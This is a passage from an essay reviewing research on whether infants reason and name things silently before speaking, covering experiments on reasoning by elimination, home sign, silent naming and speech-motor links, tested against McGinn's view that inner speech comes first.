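These results are good evidence that the infants worked out what was in the cup, but weaker evidence that they did so by thinking "umbrella or doll; not umbrella; so doll." Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, suggest that the infants were keeping track of two objects and two places. Once the umbrella turned up behind the screen, they could match the remaining object to the remaining place without ever having considered that the umbrella might be in the cup. Their pupils and gaze would change at the same moment on either account, because that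 is when they could update their picture of the scene.

Jasbi and colleagues also point out that the difference in gaze shifts was not statistically significant for the 12-month-olds alone and that the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

The same explanation fits an experiment with even younger infants. In *Disjunctive inference in preverbal infants*, Ekramnia, Mehler and Dehaene-Lambertz (2021) played a woman's voice to 10-month-olds while showing them two faces, and then paired one of the faces with a man's voice. They then played the woman's voice again and measured whether the infants preferred the other face. An infant who expects each person to have one voice could match the woman's voice to that face without thinking "or" or "not."

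Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, used tasks that infants can't solve by this kind of matching. In one task, which other researchers had developed for apes, an experimenter hides an object in one of two cups and shows that one cup is empty. Infants failed at 15 months, and their success was fragile at 17 months and reliable by 20 months. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, had pointed out that a child could succeed by simply avoiding the empty cup, so even success may not require much logic. If 12-month-olds can already reason by elimination, it is therefore surprising that 15-month-olds fail. Searching a cup is harder for a baby than watching a film, which may explain part of the gap.

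In 2023, Kinga Anna Bohus and colleagues reported signs of reasoning by elimination at 19 months in *The Scope and Role of Deduction in Infant Cognition*. According to Neuroscience News' *Toddlers Use Logic Before Language*, they showed 61 infants pairs of objects, such as an apple and a carburetor, and then named one. An infant who hears "carburetor" while looking at the carburetor might just match the strange word to the strange object. But if it glances at the apple and back, it may be checking that the word doesn't belong to the apple. The researchers found that infants made this "double check," as older children and adults do. In a second experiment, 33 infants had to work out which of two objects was hidden in a glass after seeing the other. The researchers then played a sound the infants had learned to associate with one of the objects and recorded whether they looked in the right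 place.

The double check is better evidence of elimination than long looking, because an infant who matches strange words to strange objects doesn't need to look at the apple. But the claim that this reasoning does not depend on language rests largely on finding no relevant difference between monolingual and bilingual infants. Both groups had been hearing language for 19 months. The comparison suggests that learning a second language makes little difference, but it doesn't show that infants would reason this way without any language.

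The most recent studies still disagree. For *Core Logic*, Wang and Cesana-Arlotti (2025) registered their experiments in advance, which answers one complaint about the 2018 study. They found that 14-month-olds ruled out physical possibilities that would have made a person's behavior irrational, and were surprised when the person later acted against the preference this implied. Tracking objects does not fully explain this, because the infants also had to use their expectations about people.

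On the other side, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2026), in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, studied children who could already talk. In their three-container task, one reward is certainly in one container and another is in one of the other two. A child who understands the difference between "is" and "might be" should choose the certain container. An earlier study had found that children between two and a half and three did as well as five-year-olds on a four-container version. Leahy and colleagues got the same result at first, but it disappeared when children had more trials and never appeared in the simpler three-container task. If two-year-olds struggle to use "might" when choosing a container, a one-year-old probably doesn't have a general-purpose "or," though it may be able to rule out possibilities in some situations.

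Whichever side is right, the infants were probably not reasoning silently in words. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues note that children master the spoken word "or" quite late. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts the earliest evidence that children understand negative sentences at about 18 months. Justin Halberda, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the 2018 study, told Scientific American that many people think they do most of their reasoning by silently talking to themselves. He took the study to show that infants reason in the same way before they have much language. If he is right, the study is evidence of thinking without inner speech.

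### Gestures that deaf children invent

The infants in these studies had all heard people talk, so the studies can't show what a child would do with no language to learn from. Some deaf children come closer to that situation because they cannot hear enough to learn a spoken language and their hearing parents do not sign. These children invent gestures, known as home sign, to communicate with their families.

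The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied home sign since the 1970s. In *Spontaneous Sign Systems Created by Deaf Children in Two Cultures* (1998), she and Carolyn Mylander compared four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children strung gestures together in consistent orders. For example, a child might point at a snack and then make a gesture for eating. They were also consistent about what they left out, and sometimes combined more than one proposition in a gesture sentence. The two groups' systems were very similar, although the adults around them gestured differently. The children's mothers used gestures too, but Goldin-Meadow and Mylander concluded that the children had introduced the structure themselves.

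So children can organize thoughts about who did what to what without learning a language that shows them how. This is stronger evidence than Ballard's memories, because researchers could film the gestures as the children made them. The gestures fit Fodor's view that the thoughts were already structured, but the structure could also have come from the effort to be understood, since a child who wants juice has reason to use an order of gestures that its mother can follow.

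Goldin-Meadow's *The Resilience of Language* (2003) describes a case closer to inner speech. A deaf boy copying a pattern of blocks made an arched gesture for the block he needed next. When Goldin-Meadow offered him such a block, he ignored her, apparently because the gesture was for himself. He was using an invented language to help himself think, but he was doing so visibly. Nobody knows whether he had already been making the gesture in his head.

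Home sign also suggests a limit on what children can do with innate resources alone. In *Number Without a Language Model* (2011), Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied adult home signers in Nicaragua. These adults had jobs and used money but did not reliably hold up the right number of fingers for groups larger than three. Carey would expect this of people who had never learned a list of number words. It is harder to explain if everyone is born able to think about exact numbers, although a defender of Fodor could say that the adults had the ability but too little practice using it.

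### Whether language is for thinking or for communicating

McGinn draws support from Chomsky's view that language is primarily a medium of thought. One of Chomsky's arguments is that grammar often makes sentences harder for listeners to understand. In "Which book did Mary say that John read?", the listener has to work out that "which book" belongs with "read," several words later. Repeating "which book" at the end would help. In Chomsky's theory, the phrase does occur in both places in the underlying structure, but people pronounce it only once. He infers that language is built for efficient mental computation and that speech is secondary.

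Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. Their main evidence comes from neuroscience. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what other people believe. In healthy adults, the brain regions that respond strongly to sentences are mostly inactive during such tasks. Some other people speak fluently but have serious difficulties with reasoning. They add that languages have features that make communication easier. For example, common words tend to be short, and speakers tend to keep related words close together.

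The evidence from aphasia is hard to reconcile with the idea that adults need words to think. It shows that thinking can continue after someone loses language, but it doesn't show that the person could have learned to think as well without it. A person with aphasia who can still calculate, for example, probably learned number words as a child. We also can't infer the order in which a child acquires the parts of a function from the fact that evolution favored that function.

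Jeffrey Watumull, a linguist on Chomsky's side, replied later the same year in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024). He denies that language is "for" anything and compares it to art. He thinks language creates thoughts rather than expressing existing ones, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. This would fit McGinn's view, but the comparison with art does not explain how people with aphasia can still reason. Chomsky's defenders could say that aphasia damages only words and sentences, leaving a deeper grammatical system intact. That would protect Chomsky's view but weaken McGinn's, since a system that survives without words is not inner speech.

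Other neuroscientists objected in 2025 to the evidence from brain scans. They suspect that the language network looks compact partly because researchers average scans across people and subtract activity in one task from activity in another. They expect studies of natural conversation to show that language is spread widely across the brain. If so, an inactive language network would be weaker evidence that someone is thinking without language, but the evidence from people with aphasia would still need explaining.

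If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, McGinn loses the support he draws from Chomsky. He could still be right that inner speech comes before outer speech, since a baby might practice silently to communicate later.

### From thoughts to silent words

Suppose Fodor was right and babies think in Mentalese from birth. A girl could then think about a dog in Mentalese for months before she first says "dog" aloud. Fodor's theory doesn't require her to have silently said the English word in the meantime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inner speech on his theory can at most express thoughts that occur in Mentalese. Spoken words can express them too, so the girl could go straight from the thought to the spoken word.

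Even impressive reasoning in babies who don't yet talk therefore can't establish McGinn's view that inner speech comes before outer speech. Mentalese has no sounds, so better evidence would be a sign that the sound of the English word came to mind when the girl thought about the dog.

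## What infants understand and silently name before they say it

Babies understand some words months before they say their first, which most do at around twelve months. *ERP correlates of word onset priming in infants and young children* (Becker, Schild and Friedrich, 2014) summarizes experiments in which six-month-olds looked toward a video of their mother when they heard "mommy" and toward a banana when they heard "banana." The banana finding comes from a 2012 study by Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley, who tested infants between six and nine months old.

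By the time children start talking, they understand many more words than they say. Styles, Plunkett and Duta (2015), in *Infant VEPs reveal neural correlates of implicit naming*, asked the parents of fifteen 14-month-olds which words on a standard list their children understood and which they said. The median infant understood 99 and said 8. Becker and colleagues asked German parents about 40 common words. On average, parents thought their 12-month-olds understood about 15 and their 18-month-olds about 33. The figure for the younger children is probably too low, because a baby who understands "banana" may only glance at one.

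McGinn could say that children spend these months speaking silently. But there is a simpler explanation.

### Recognizing a word and recalling it

A baby that has stored the sound and meaning of "dog" can understand the word just by recognizing it when someone says it. To say the word, the baby has to recall the sound unprompted and get its mouth to produce it, both of which are harder. Similarly, an English tourist in Rome may understand the word *uscita* above a door but be unable to remember it when asking someone for the exit, and understanding the sign isn't evidence that the tourist has been silently speaking Italian.

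Infants seem to store the sounds of words early. Becker and colleagues played infants a syllable and then a whole word, which either began with that syllable (*ma*, then *Mama*) or did not (*so*, then *Mama*). They recorded electrical activity from the scalp at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months of age. They concluded that infants use the start of a word to predict how it will continue, and that children do not retrieve stored words the way adults do until after their second birthday.

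Toddlers also think of what words mean without seeing a picture. In *Implicit meaning in 18-month-old toddlers*, Delle Luche, Durrant and colleagues played toddlers lists of spoken words. The toddlers listened longer when all the words came from one category, such as animals, than when the list mixed clothes with food.

In all these experiments, infants responded to a word they heard, whereas McGinn's baby has to come up with a word when nobody has spoken. To test for this, researchers have to find an effect of a word that neither they nor the baby said aloud.

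### A name that nobody said

Mani and Plunkett (2010), in *In the Infant's Mind's Ear*, found a way to do this with 27 infants of about 18 months. In one trial, an infant sits on a parent's lap in front of a screen. A picture of a cat appears in silence for a second and a half. The screen goes blank for a fifth of a second, then pictures of a cup and a shoe appear side by side. Almost immediately, a recorded voice says "cup." For the next two seconds, cameras record which picture the infant looks at.

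Other infants first see a picture of teeth in silence, then see the same cup and shoe and hear the same word. Cats are no more related to cups than teeth are, but "cat" and "cup" begin with the same sound. So if infants respond differently to "cup" after seeing a cat than after seeing teeth, they have presumably thought of the word "cat".

Each infant had 16 trials, and in half of them the name of the silent picture began with the same consonant as the word that followed. In those trials, infants spent 58% of their looking time on the picture that the voice had named. In the others they spent 49%, no better than chance. The silent pictures themselves did not cause this difference, because each one appeared equally often in both kinds of trial. For example, some infants saw a cat before hearing a word that starts with a different consonant, such as "bike."

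The infants' eye movements suggest how this happened. If an infant was already looking at the cup when the voice said "cup," it looked away after an average of 992 milliseconds in trials with matching sounds and 853 milliseconds in the others. If it was looking at the shoe, the silent picture made no difference to how quickly it switched to the cup. Mani and Plunkett propose that an infant with "cat" in mind keeps looking at the cup because the word starts as it expected, while an infant with "teeth" in mind is more likely to look elsewhere because the word is unexpected.

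Infants did no better than chance after an unrelated picture, which is odd because 18-month-olds normally look at a familiar object when someone names it. Mani and Plunkett think the unrelated name probably interfered, rather than the related name helping, though their experiment could not establish this.

Another worry is that infants can't silently name a picture if they haven't learned the word for it. The pictures included a deer, and only 11% of British 18-month-olds know the word "deer." When Mani and Plunkett excluded trials with any word the infant didn't know, according to its parents, they lost about a third of the trials. The difference shrank to 58% versus 52% but remained statistically significant.

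The experiment is good evidence that part of a word's sound can come to mind when an infant sees a picture. It can't show how much of the word comes to mind, because "cat" and "cup" share only their first consonant.

### Why two-year-olds do the opposite

If silent naming is real, it should also appear in older toddlers. Mani and Plunkett (2011), in *Phonological priming and cohort effects in toddlers*, repeated the experiment with 32 two-year-olds and found the opposite effect. These children looked at the named picture less when the silent picture's name began with the same sound. A second experiment with 28 children gave the same result.

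Mani, Durrant and Floccia (2012), in *Activation of phonological and semantic codes in toddlers*, tested a longer chain of associations. Two-year-olds saw a picture of a boat in silence and then heard "cup." Boats are unrelated to cups, but "boat" sounds like "bowl," and bowls go with cups. This time, pictures linked to the word in this indirect way led to more looking.

| Experiment | Age | Looking at the named picture after a related silent picture | After an unrelated one |
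|---|---|---|---|
| Mani and Plunkett, cat then "cup" | 18 months | 58% | 49% |
| Mani and Plunkett, same pictures | 24 months | 58% | 63% |
| Mani and Plunkett, second experiment | 24 months | 49% | 57% |
| Mani and colleagues, boat then "cup" | 24 months | 55% | 49% |

Mani and Plunkett attribute the reversal to how many words children know. Their two-year-olds knew an average of 39 words beginning with "b," but only about 20 beginning with "k." When a child who has just seen a bed hears "boot," many other "b" words may come to mind and compete with it. An 18-month-old knows fewer words, so fewer compete. In line with this, the two-year-olds were worse at recognizing "b" words than other words, even when no picture came first.

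Later research supports the idea that vocabulary matters. In *A longitudinal study of the role of vocabulary size on priming effects*, Avila Varela, Arias-Trejo and Mani tested the same German toddlers at 18, 21 and 24 months. The effect of similar-sounding words depended on how many words a child knew at the time, even after the researchers accounted for age.

The reversal weakens the evidence for silent naming, because researchers who can explain both more looking and less looking are more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one. But it doesn't refute silent naming, since a picture that nobody named aloud still affected how children responded to a word that had only a sound in common with the picture's name.

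### When nobody names anything

In all of these experiments, a voice named one of the pictures in every trial. Toddlers might have worked out that this was a naming game and started naming the pictures silently too. If so, the experiments don't show that toddlers name things silently when they are just looking around.

Khan, Geojo and colleagues, in *Spontaneous Verbal Labeling in 24-month-old Infants*, dealt with this by never naming anything. The 24 two-year-olds saw pictures of a cup, then a dog and a box, and heard only an "ooh" or an "ah" to keep their attention. The word "cup" sounds like "cat," and cats are similar to dogs. Adults who rated the pictures saw almost no connection between cups and dogs, so any effect of the cup would presumably have to come from the unspoken words.

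The children looked at the dog less after seeing a cup than after seeing an unrelated object such as a house. The difference occurred between about half a second and one second after the dog and the box appeared. Khan and colleagues had not predicted this timing, so they searched the whole two seconds, using a statistical test that accounts for such a search.

It is not obvious why the cup made children look at the dog less. The name "cup" might have made it harder to think of "dog," or it might have made it easier, so that the children finished with the dog sooner and looked away. In the boat and cup experiment, a similar chain of words made children look more. But in that experiment the words shared their first two sounds and the children were told where to look, so the two results may not conflict. Still, the evidence would be more convincing if someone could predict in advance whether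 children will look more or less.

When the experimenters asked the children afterwards to name the silent pictures aloud, 92% of those who answered got a typical picture right. So the experiment is evidence that two-year-olds silently name things without being prompted, but not that they do so before they can name them aloud.

### Words that children do not say yet

Ngon and Peperkamp (2016), in *What infants know about the unsaid*, came much closer to testing McGinn's claim. They chose words that 21-month-olds learning French understood but did not yet try to say. They showed the infants pictures of the things these words name, in silence, and tested whether the infants could sort the pictures by the length of their names. In French, for example, *chat* (cat) has one syllable and *éléphant* has three. To measure this, they used anticipatory eye movements, which are looks toward where the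 infants expected something to appear.

The infants did better than chance when the names had one syllable versus three, but not one versus two. Telling one syllable from three requires more than the first consonant, so this result fills the main gap in the cat and cup experiment. It is also the best evidence that children can recall the sound of a word before they start saying it.

The failure with one and two syllables is harder to interpret. The infants may have had only a rough impression of each word's length, or they may have had the whole word in mind but found the sorting too difficult. Either way, the result is about particular words. Children of 21 months usually say plenty of others, so these infants were not in the kind of silent stage that McGinn's stronger claim requires.

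Styles and colleagues studied 14-month-olds, who were closer to the beginning of speech. The infants looked at pictures of familiar things, such as a sock or a bird, for one second before a voice said a word. During that second, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They compared the activity for pictures whose names an infant understood, according to its parents, with the activity for pictures whose names it did not. Because different infants knew different words, the same sock could be in the first group for one infant and the second for another.

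The recordings began to differ about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared, mainly over the front and left of the head. Another difference began at about 400 milliseconds and was strongest on the right. Styles and colleagues suggest that the early difference may reflect the name coming to mind. The timing is plausible, since adults can use the sounds of a picture's name within about 200 milliseconds.

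These infants said so few words that most of the names they understood must have been ones they did not say. But this study is much weaker evidence than the French experiment. Styles and colleagues reanalyzed data from a study with a different purpose, and only 15 of the original 39 infants provided enough usable recordings. They searched for the time windows in which the recordings differed most, without correcting for the number of windows they examined, and they say the result needs replication. Also, even if the recordings differ depending on whether an infant knows the word "sock", that does not show that the word was in the infant's mind when it saw a sock, because learning what something is called might change how an infant looks at it.

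Styles and colleagues describe an earlier study by their group that dealt with sounds more directly. In it, 14-month-olds looked at a picture and then heard either its name or something else. When the spoken word began with the wrong sound, the infants' brain responses differed within 150 to 250 milliseconds. They could hardly have reacted so fast without some expectation of how the word would begin.

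### Whether toddlers use the names

McGinn's model requires the child to do something with the names that come to mind. Bergelson and Swingley (2013), in *Young Toddlers' Word Comprehension Is Flexible and Efficient*, looked for one possible use. A toddler who sees a cup might silently say "cup" and then check whether the next word they hear matches.

Researchers tested 77 toddlers, who were 21 months old on average. Some of the pictures they used had two natural names, such as a cup of juice, which could be "cup" or "juice." Others, such as an apple, had only one likely name. The toddlers saw two pictures in silence for two seconds and then heard a sentence such as "Can you find the juice?"

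A toddler looking at a cup of juice might silently call it "cup." If toddlers check the sound of the word they hear against the name they chose, "juice" should then seem wrong and the toddler should look away. About half the toddlers would have chosen the name they don't hear, and Bergelson and Swingley calculated that toddlers would then look away from the correct picture in about 43% of trials. The toddlers actually looked away in 31%, almost exactly as often as from pictures with only one name.

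An earlier experiment by Swingley and Anne Fernald suggests the same thing. Two-year-olds who were looking at a ball quickly looked away when they heard "shoe," but not when they heard the made-up word "meb." Neither word sounds like "ball," so children who were only checking sounds should have reacted to both in the same way. The children seem to have been working out what each word meant.

Bergelson and Swingley's results leave open the possibility that toddlers sometimes name things silently. They point out that a single picture shown in silence may encourage naming in a way that two pictures and a running sentence do not. Both "cup" and "juice" might also come to mind at once, in which case neither word would be a surprise. But that possibility doesn't help McGinn much, because someone who silently *says* what is in front of them normally picks one name for it.

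Khan (2013), in *Thinking in words*, looked at whether people also use silent naming to remember things. Children and adults saw four pictures for five seconds and then had to say whether a fifth picture matched one of them. Two of the four had short names and two had long ones. A person who names the pictures should spend longer on the ones with long names, because those names take longer to say.

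When Khan asked people to name the pictures aloud, four-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults all looked longer at pictures with long names. Without that instruction, adults still looked longer at those pictures, by 77 milliseconds on average. Seven-year-olds showed the same pattern once Khan allowed for how quickly people recognized each picture. Four-year-olds instead looked 101 milliseconds longer at the pictures with short names, apparently because those pictures were slightly harder to recognize.

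Two-year-olds seem to name pictures silently when they have no reason to, while four-year-olds seem not to do so even when it would help them. Khan explains this by distinguishing automatic from strategic naming. A name may come to a toddler's mind automatically, but children learn to use names on purpose later, around the age at which they begin to rehearse lists in their heads.

This seems to me the most natural way to reconcile the two results, but they come from very different tasks. Four-year-olds may think of each name so briefly that its length doesn't affect where they look, so their result is not strong evidence that they can't speak silently on purpose. But it makes it less likely that one-year-olds regularly speak silently on purpose.

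### Having a word in mind and saying it

Suppose you see a neighbor across the street and the name "Tom" comes to mind on its own. You then silently tell yourself, "Tom still has my ladder." Saying that sentence is something you do, and the sentence can be true or false. McGinn's model is about this kind of silent speech, but the experiments with infants have at most found names coming to mind.

Research on bilingual people shows how different activating an object's name can be from talking silently to oneself. Von Holzen and Mani (2014), in *Bilinguals implicitly name objects in both their languages*, report that when bilinguals see a familiar object, its names in both languages become active, even in an experiment conducted in their first language. For a German who also speaks English, seeing a dog might activate both "Hund" and "dog". But if she silently remarked that the dog looked hungry,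 she would normally do so in one language.

The same distinction affects what the French experiment shows about whether inner speech comes first. To name a dog aloud on seeing it, a child has to retrieve the word "dog" and then pronounce it, so the child can't learn to name the dog aloud before learning to retrieve the word. We should therefore expect most words to come to mind silently before children can say them, even if McGinn is wrong. A child who can retrieve "éléphant" but can't yet pronounce it may simply be stuck at the last step.

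Khan and colleagues also argue for early inner speech. In their account, people speak silently when they retrieve a word and its sounds without planning mouth movements. Children have what they need for this as soon as they start learning language, so they might think in words very early. That is a good reason to take McGinn's idea seriously, but children could have what silent speech requires without using it to tell themselves anything.

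The results do create a problem for Vygotsky's followers, who usually place the shift to inner speech between the ages of about four and seven. Some of them have treated signs that a child is using the sounds of words as evidence of inner speech, and by that standard two-year-olds already have it. Khan and colleagues suggest that Vygotsky's followers could distinguish this early verbal activity from "true" inner speech, which would still come later. This seems reasonable, but it would mean that the infant experiments can't support McGinn.

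The experiments also do not rule out the view that inner and outer speech develop together. The youngest infants who showed any evidence of silent naming were 14 months old, and all of them already said at least one word. To show that silent naming comes first, researchers would need to find it in infants who do not say any words. They could test six-month-olds who understand "banana," but infants that young know so few words that it would be hard to find enough pairs like "cat" and "cup."

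### How to tell the difference

A better experiment would give toddlers a reason to use a name in one situation and no reason in another. They should silently say the name more often in the first situation if they can do so on purpose, and equally often in both if names come to mind automatically.

Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects*, let 12- and 15-month-olds hear a new word for an object that was out of sight, and later tested which of two unfamiliar objects the infants thought the word meant. Researchers could adapt this method by showing infants the object without anyone naming it.

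Suppose an 18-month-old understands "duck" but doesn't say it. She watches a yellow toy duck go into a box and waits five seconds. She has learned two games, each with its own music. In the word game, a voice says a word after the wait, and the box lights up and plays a tune if the word names the hidden toy. In the color game, a patch of color appears instead, and the box lights up if it matches the toy's color. The child can predict what the box will do in either game, but the name "duck" helps her only in the word game.

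On a few trials, the researchers would replace the usual ending with a test like Mani and Plunkett's. The child would see a doll and a chair and hear "doll," which begins like "duck." If seeing the duck automatically brings its name to mind, the name should have the same effect in both games, and that effect should fade during the wait. If the child silently repeats "duck" to keep it ready, the effect should last through the wait in the word game but not in the color game. The researchers would have to run the test after both short and long waits and predict the direction of the effect in advance.

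A difference between the games would show that toddlers have some control over silent words before they can say them aloud, but not that they assert anything. A child might keep the word "duck" in mind without telling herself that there is a duck in the box.

Silent sentences would be better evidence of that, and McGinn's stronger claim also predicts them. English speakers say "the dog bites the shoe," while Japanese speakers put the verb last. Suppose toddlers in Leeds and Osaka who say only single words watch the same silent film of a dog biting a shoe. If they merely think of a name for each thing they notice, the words should come to mind in much the same order in both cities. If they silently describe the scene, the word for biting should come before the word for the shoe in Leeds and after it in Osaka. Current methods may not be precise enough to detect this difference in children so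 young.

None of this would establish that silent speech helps children learn to talk. For that, researchers would have to change how much silent naming children do. They could choose object names that a group of toddlers understand but don't say, and make sure the toddlers hear them all equally often. Every day, the toddlers would see some of the objects in silence, and see the others just as often while a recording of unrelated speech played. Bergelson and Swingley suggest that ongoing speech may disrupt silent naming. If it does, and silent naming helps, the toddlers should start saying the names of the objects they saw in silence before the names of the others.

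## How words become connected to the mouth or the hands

A child who can speak silently still has to connect that skill to some part of the body before anyone else can hear or see the words. McGinn thinks this happens late. He calls the larynx, or voice box, "very much a Johnny-come-lately" and adds that the brain's speech centers might never become connected to it. Babies use the larynx from their first cry, so he presumably means that its connection with language comes late.

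The connection between words and the mouth or hands could form in the first months of life in almost every child and still be optional. Researchers have to study babies who are learning to talk to find out whether it forms late, and people who cannot talk to find out whether it is optional.

An early connection between language and the mouth or hands would count against McGinn's picture of a child who masters language without regard to the body and only then looks for a way to express it. It would not refute the claim that inner speech comes before outer speech, because a baby whose brain linked the sound "d" with a tongue movement at three months might still say "dog" silently before saying it aloud.

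### Motor areas in the brains of listening babies

In *Infants' brain responses to speech suggest Analysis by Synthesis*, Kuhl, Ramírez and colleagues (2014) recorded the faint magnetic fields that active brain cells produce in American infants aged 7 and 11 months. The infants repeatedly heard a syllable that English speakers would call "da." Occasionally a different syllable replaced it, either an English "ta" or a Spanish "da" that English does not use. The brain produces an extra response when it detects such a change, and the researchers estimated where in the brain that response came from.

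At 7 months, areas that process sound and a frontal area that helps plan speech each responded about equally to the English and Spanish syllables. At 11 months, the sound areas responded more to the English syllable and the frontal area more to the Spanish one, as in adults. Kuhl and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12-month-olds in Finland who heard Finnish and Mandarin syllables. In these infants, the cerebellum, which helps control movement, also responded more to the foreign sounds.

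Their explanation is that listeners identify speech sounds partly by guessing which mouth movements would produce them and checking the guess against what they heard. The movements for foreign sounds are harder to guess, so the motor areas work harder. In *Months Before They Start to Talk, Babies are Mentally Rehearsing Speech*, Dean quotes Kuhl as saying that "the baby's brain is engaged in trying to talk back right from the start."

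If so, the brain is working on how to move the mouth for speech about five months before most babies say a word. By about 12 weeks babies make sounds that resonate somewhat like speech, and by 20 weeks they imitate vowels. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that babies learn from their own noises which mouth movements make which sounds, and later use that knowledge in silence. This is nearly the reverse of McGinn's order, although cooing is not outer speech because it contains no words.

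The recordings are weaker evidence than Kuhl's comment suggests. Only 17 of the 49 infants in the American experiment provided usable data, and a direct comparison of the 7- and 11-month-olds found no significant difference. The Finnish experiment kept data from 16 of its 32 infants. Activity in the frontal area also may not mean that the brain is planning a movement, because the area is involved in other tasks.

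Even if the babies were silently imitating what they heard, the syllables were meaningless. A baby that silently echoes "da" hasn't named or asserted anything. The recordings are therefore evidence about when the brain connects speech sounds with the mouth, but they don't settle either the precedence claim or the enablement claim.

### Holding a baby's tongue still

If babies use their mouths to help them hear, interfering with the mouth should affect what they hear. Bruderer, Danielson and colleagues (2015) tested this with teething toys in *Sensorimotor influences on speech perception in infancy*. They used two Hindi sounds that English-speaking adults hear as the same "d," one made with the tip of the tongue behind the teeth and the other with the tip curled back. Six-month-olds from English-speaking homes can tell these sounds apart, although they have presumably never heard the contrast.

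The babies looked at a checkerboard while a loudspeaker played either a mixture of the two sounds or one of them repeatedly. Babies tend to look longer when what they hear keeps changing. Twenty-four babies took part in each of three experiments, and in two a caregiver held a toy in the baby's mouth.

| What was in the baby's mouth | Looking time, mixed sounds | Looking time, one sound repeated |
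|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Flat toy that pressed on the tip of the tongue | 9.8 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| U-shaped toy that left the tip of the tongue free | 11.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Only the babies with the flat toy seemed not to notice the difference. The U-shaped toy did not have this effect, so Bruderer and colleagues concluded that the flat toy interfered by restraining the tongue and not merely by distracting the baby.

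The linguists Hale and Kissock dispute this in *The perception-production link and linguistic theory* (2019). Each baby heard four pairs of trials, and Hale and Kissock estimated the results for each pair from the published graphs. Babies with the flat toy looked longer during the mixed sounds in the first two pairs but longer during the repeated sound in the last two, so the differences almost cancel out in the average. Hale and Kissock argue that a baby who prefers either one must have noticed the difference between them. When they ignored which one the babies preferred, the average difference in looking time was 0.64 seconds with the flat toy and 0.66 seconds with the other.

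However, ignoring the direction makes every difference positive. Looking times vary by chance, so even babies who heard no difference would seem to have noticed one. Bruderer and colleagues had checked whether the babies' preference changed from pair to pair and found no significant change. But the result without a toy was itself only barely significant, and three looking-time experiments of this size can't settle the question.

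Hale and Kissock also object on logical grounds. A baby's brain must already have told two sounds apart to plan a different tongue movement for each, so the planning can't be what allows it to do so. This is a good objection to the view that babies hear speech only by means of movement, but less of a problem for the view that movement helps. A baby could get a rough impression from its ears alone, and the feeling of a trapped tongue could then interfere with a fine distinction.

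A later experiment from the same laboratory provides better evidence. Choi, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues, in *Neural indicators of articulator-specific sensorimotor influences on infant speech perception*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 3-month-olds. One group of 22 listened with nothing in their mouths, and their brains responded both when "ba" changed to "da" and when one Hindi "d" changed to another. Another 22 listened while a toy held down the tip of the tongue. Their brains also responded to the change from "ba" to "da," but not to the change between the Hindi sounds.

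People make "b" with the lips, so a baby can tell "ba" from "da" by whether the lips are involved. Both Hindi sounds need the tip of the tongue. With the same toy in their mouths, the same babies could tell "ba" from "da" but not one Hindi sound from the other, so distraction is unlikely to explain the failure. The toy also had some other effect, since the response to "ba" and "da" came earlier and over a different part of the head than without it. But this is the strongest evidence that babies connect speech sounds with specific parts of the mouth long before they can talk.

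It also casts doubt on the idea that babies learn the connection by babbling. Babies usually start to babble syllables such as "ba" at seven to nine months, but the babies in this study were three months old. Choi and colleagues suggest that babies may learn the connection from sucking, from their early noises, or from moving their mouths before birth.

McGinn could reply that a connection between sounds and tongue positions is not yet a connection between words and speech, since a three-month-old has no words. That is true, but the early connection makes the last step of his model much smaller. By the time a child has the word "dog," its brain may already have learned a good deal about how to say "d." McGinn imagines the child playing with silent strings of words and "only later wondering how best to express" its thoughts, but a hearing child probably has little left to work out by then.

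### What babbling adds

The sound of a consonant can change a lot depending on the vowel that follows, because the mouth is already getting ready for that vowel. The "d" in "dee" and the "d" in "doo" are physically different sounds, yet adults hear the same consonant. One explanation is that listeners recognize the movement used to make both. If this were the only way to group the sounds together, babies who can't yet make the movement should fail to do so.

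Mersad and Dehaene-Lambertz, in *Electrophysiological evidence of phonetic normalization across coarticulation in infants*, found that infants can recognize the same consonant before different vowels. Twenty-five French infants, about 12 weeks old, heard three syllables that began with the same consonant but had different vowels. A fourth syllable, with a new vowel, either kept the consonant or switched it between "b" and "g". The infants' brains responded differently when the consonant switched than when it stayed the same, even though children of this age do not produce either consonant.

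The infants did not need to see the speaker's mouth either. In some trials a video showed it moving, and in others a surgical mask hid it while she blinked in time with the syllables. The response was, if anything, clearer with the mask. Mersad and Dehaene-Lambertz point out that even quails can learn to group consonants across vowels, so the sound alone must carry enough information.

In *The role of production abilities in the perception of consonant category*, Vilain, Dole and colleagues (2019) doubt that these infants had recognized a consonant. The syllable "gi" probably sounds more like "ga" than "bi" does, so an infant who has heard several "g" syllables might notice "bi" simply because it sounds less like the others.

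Vilain and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing whether infants could match what they heard with what they saw. They played 45 French infants, aged 6 or 9 months, syllables such as "bi," "be," "bo" and "bu." Then they showed them two silent videos of a woman, one saying "ba" and one saying "da." To pick out the right video, an infant had to recognize the consonant across several vowels and know what it looks like when spoken with a different one.

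The 28 infants who already babbled strings of "b" or "d" syllables, according to their parents, looked more at the matching video than they had before hearing the sounds. The other 17 did not. Only babbling with these consonants predicted success, not babbling in general. In a second experiment with "v" and "z," which infants of this age rarely produce, neither babblers nor non-babblers matched the sounds with the videos.

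Most of the successful group were nine months old and most of the others were six months old, so it is hard to separate the effect of babbling from that of age. The second experiment helps, because being nine months old and babbling well was not enough for every pair of consonants. But "v" and "z" may just be harder. Infants who hear a consonant clearly may also start babbling it sooner, in which case good perception would lead to babbling, not the other way around.

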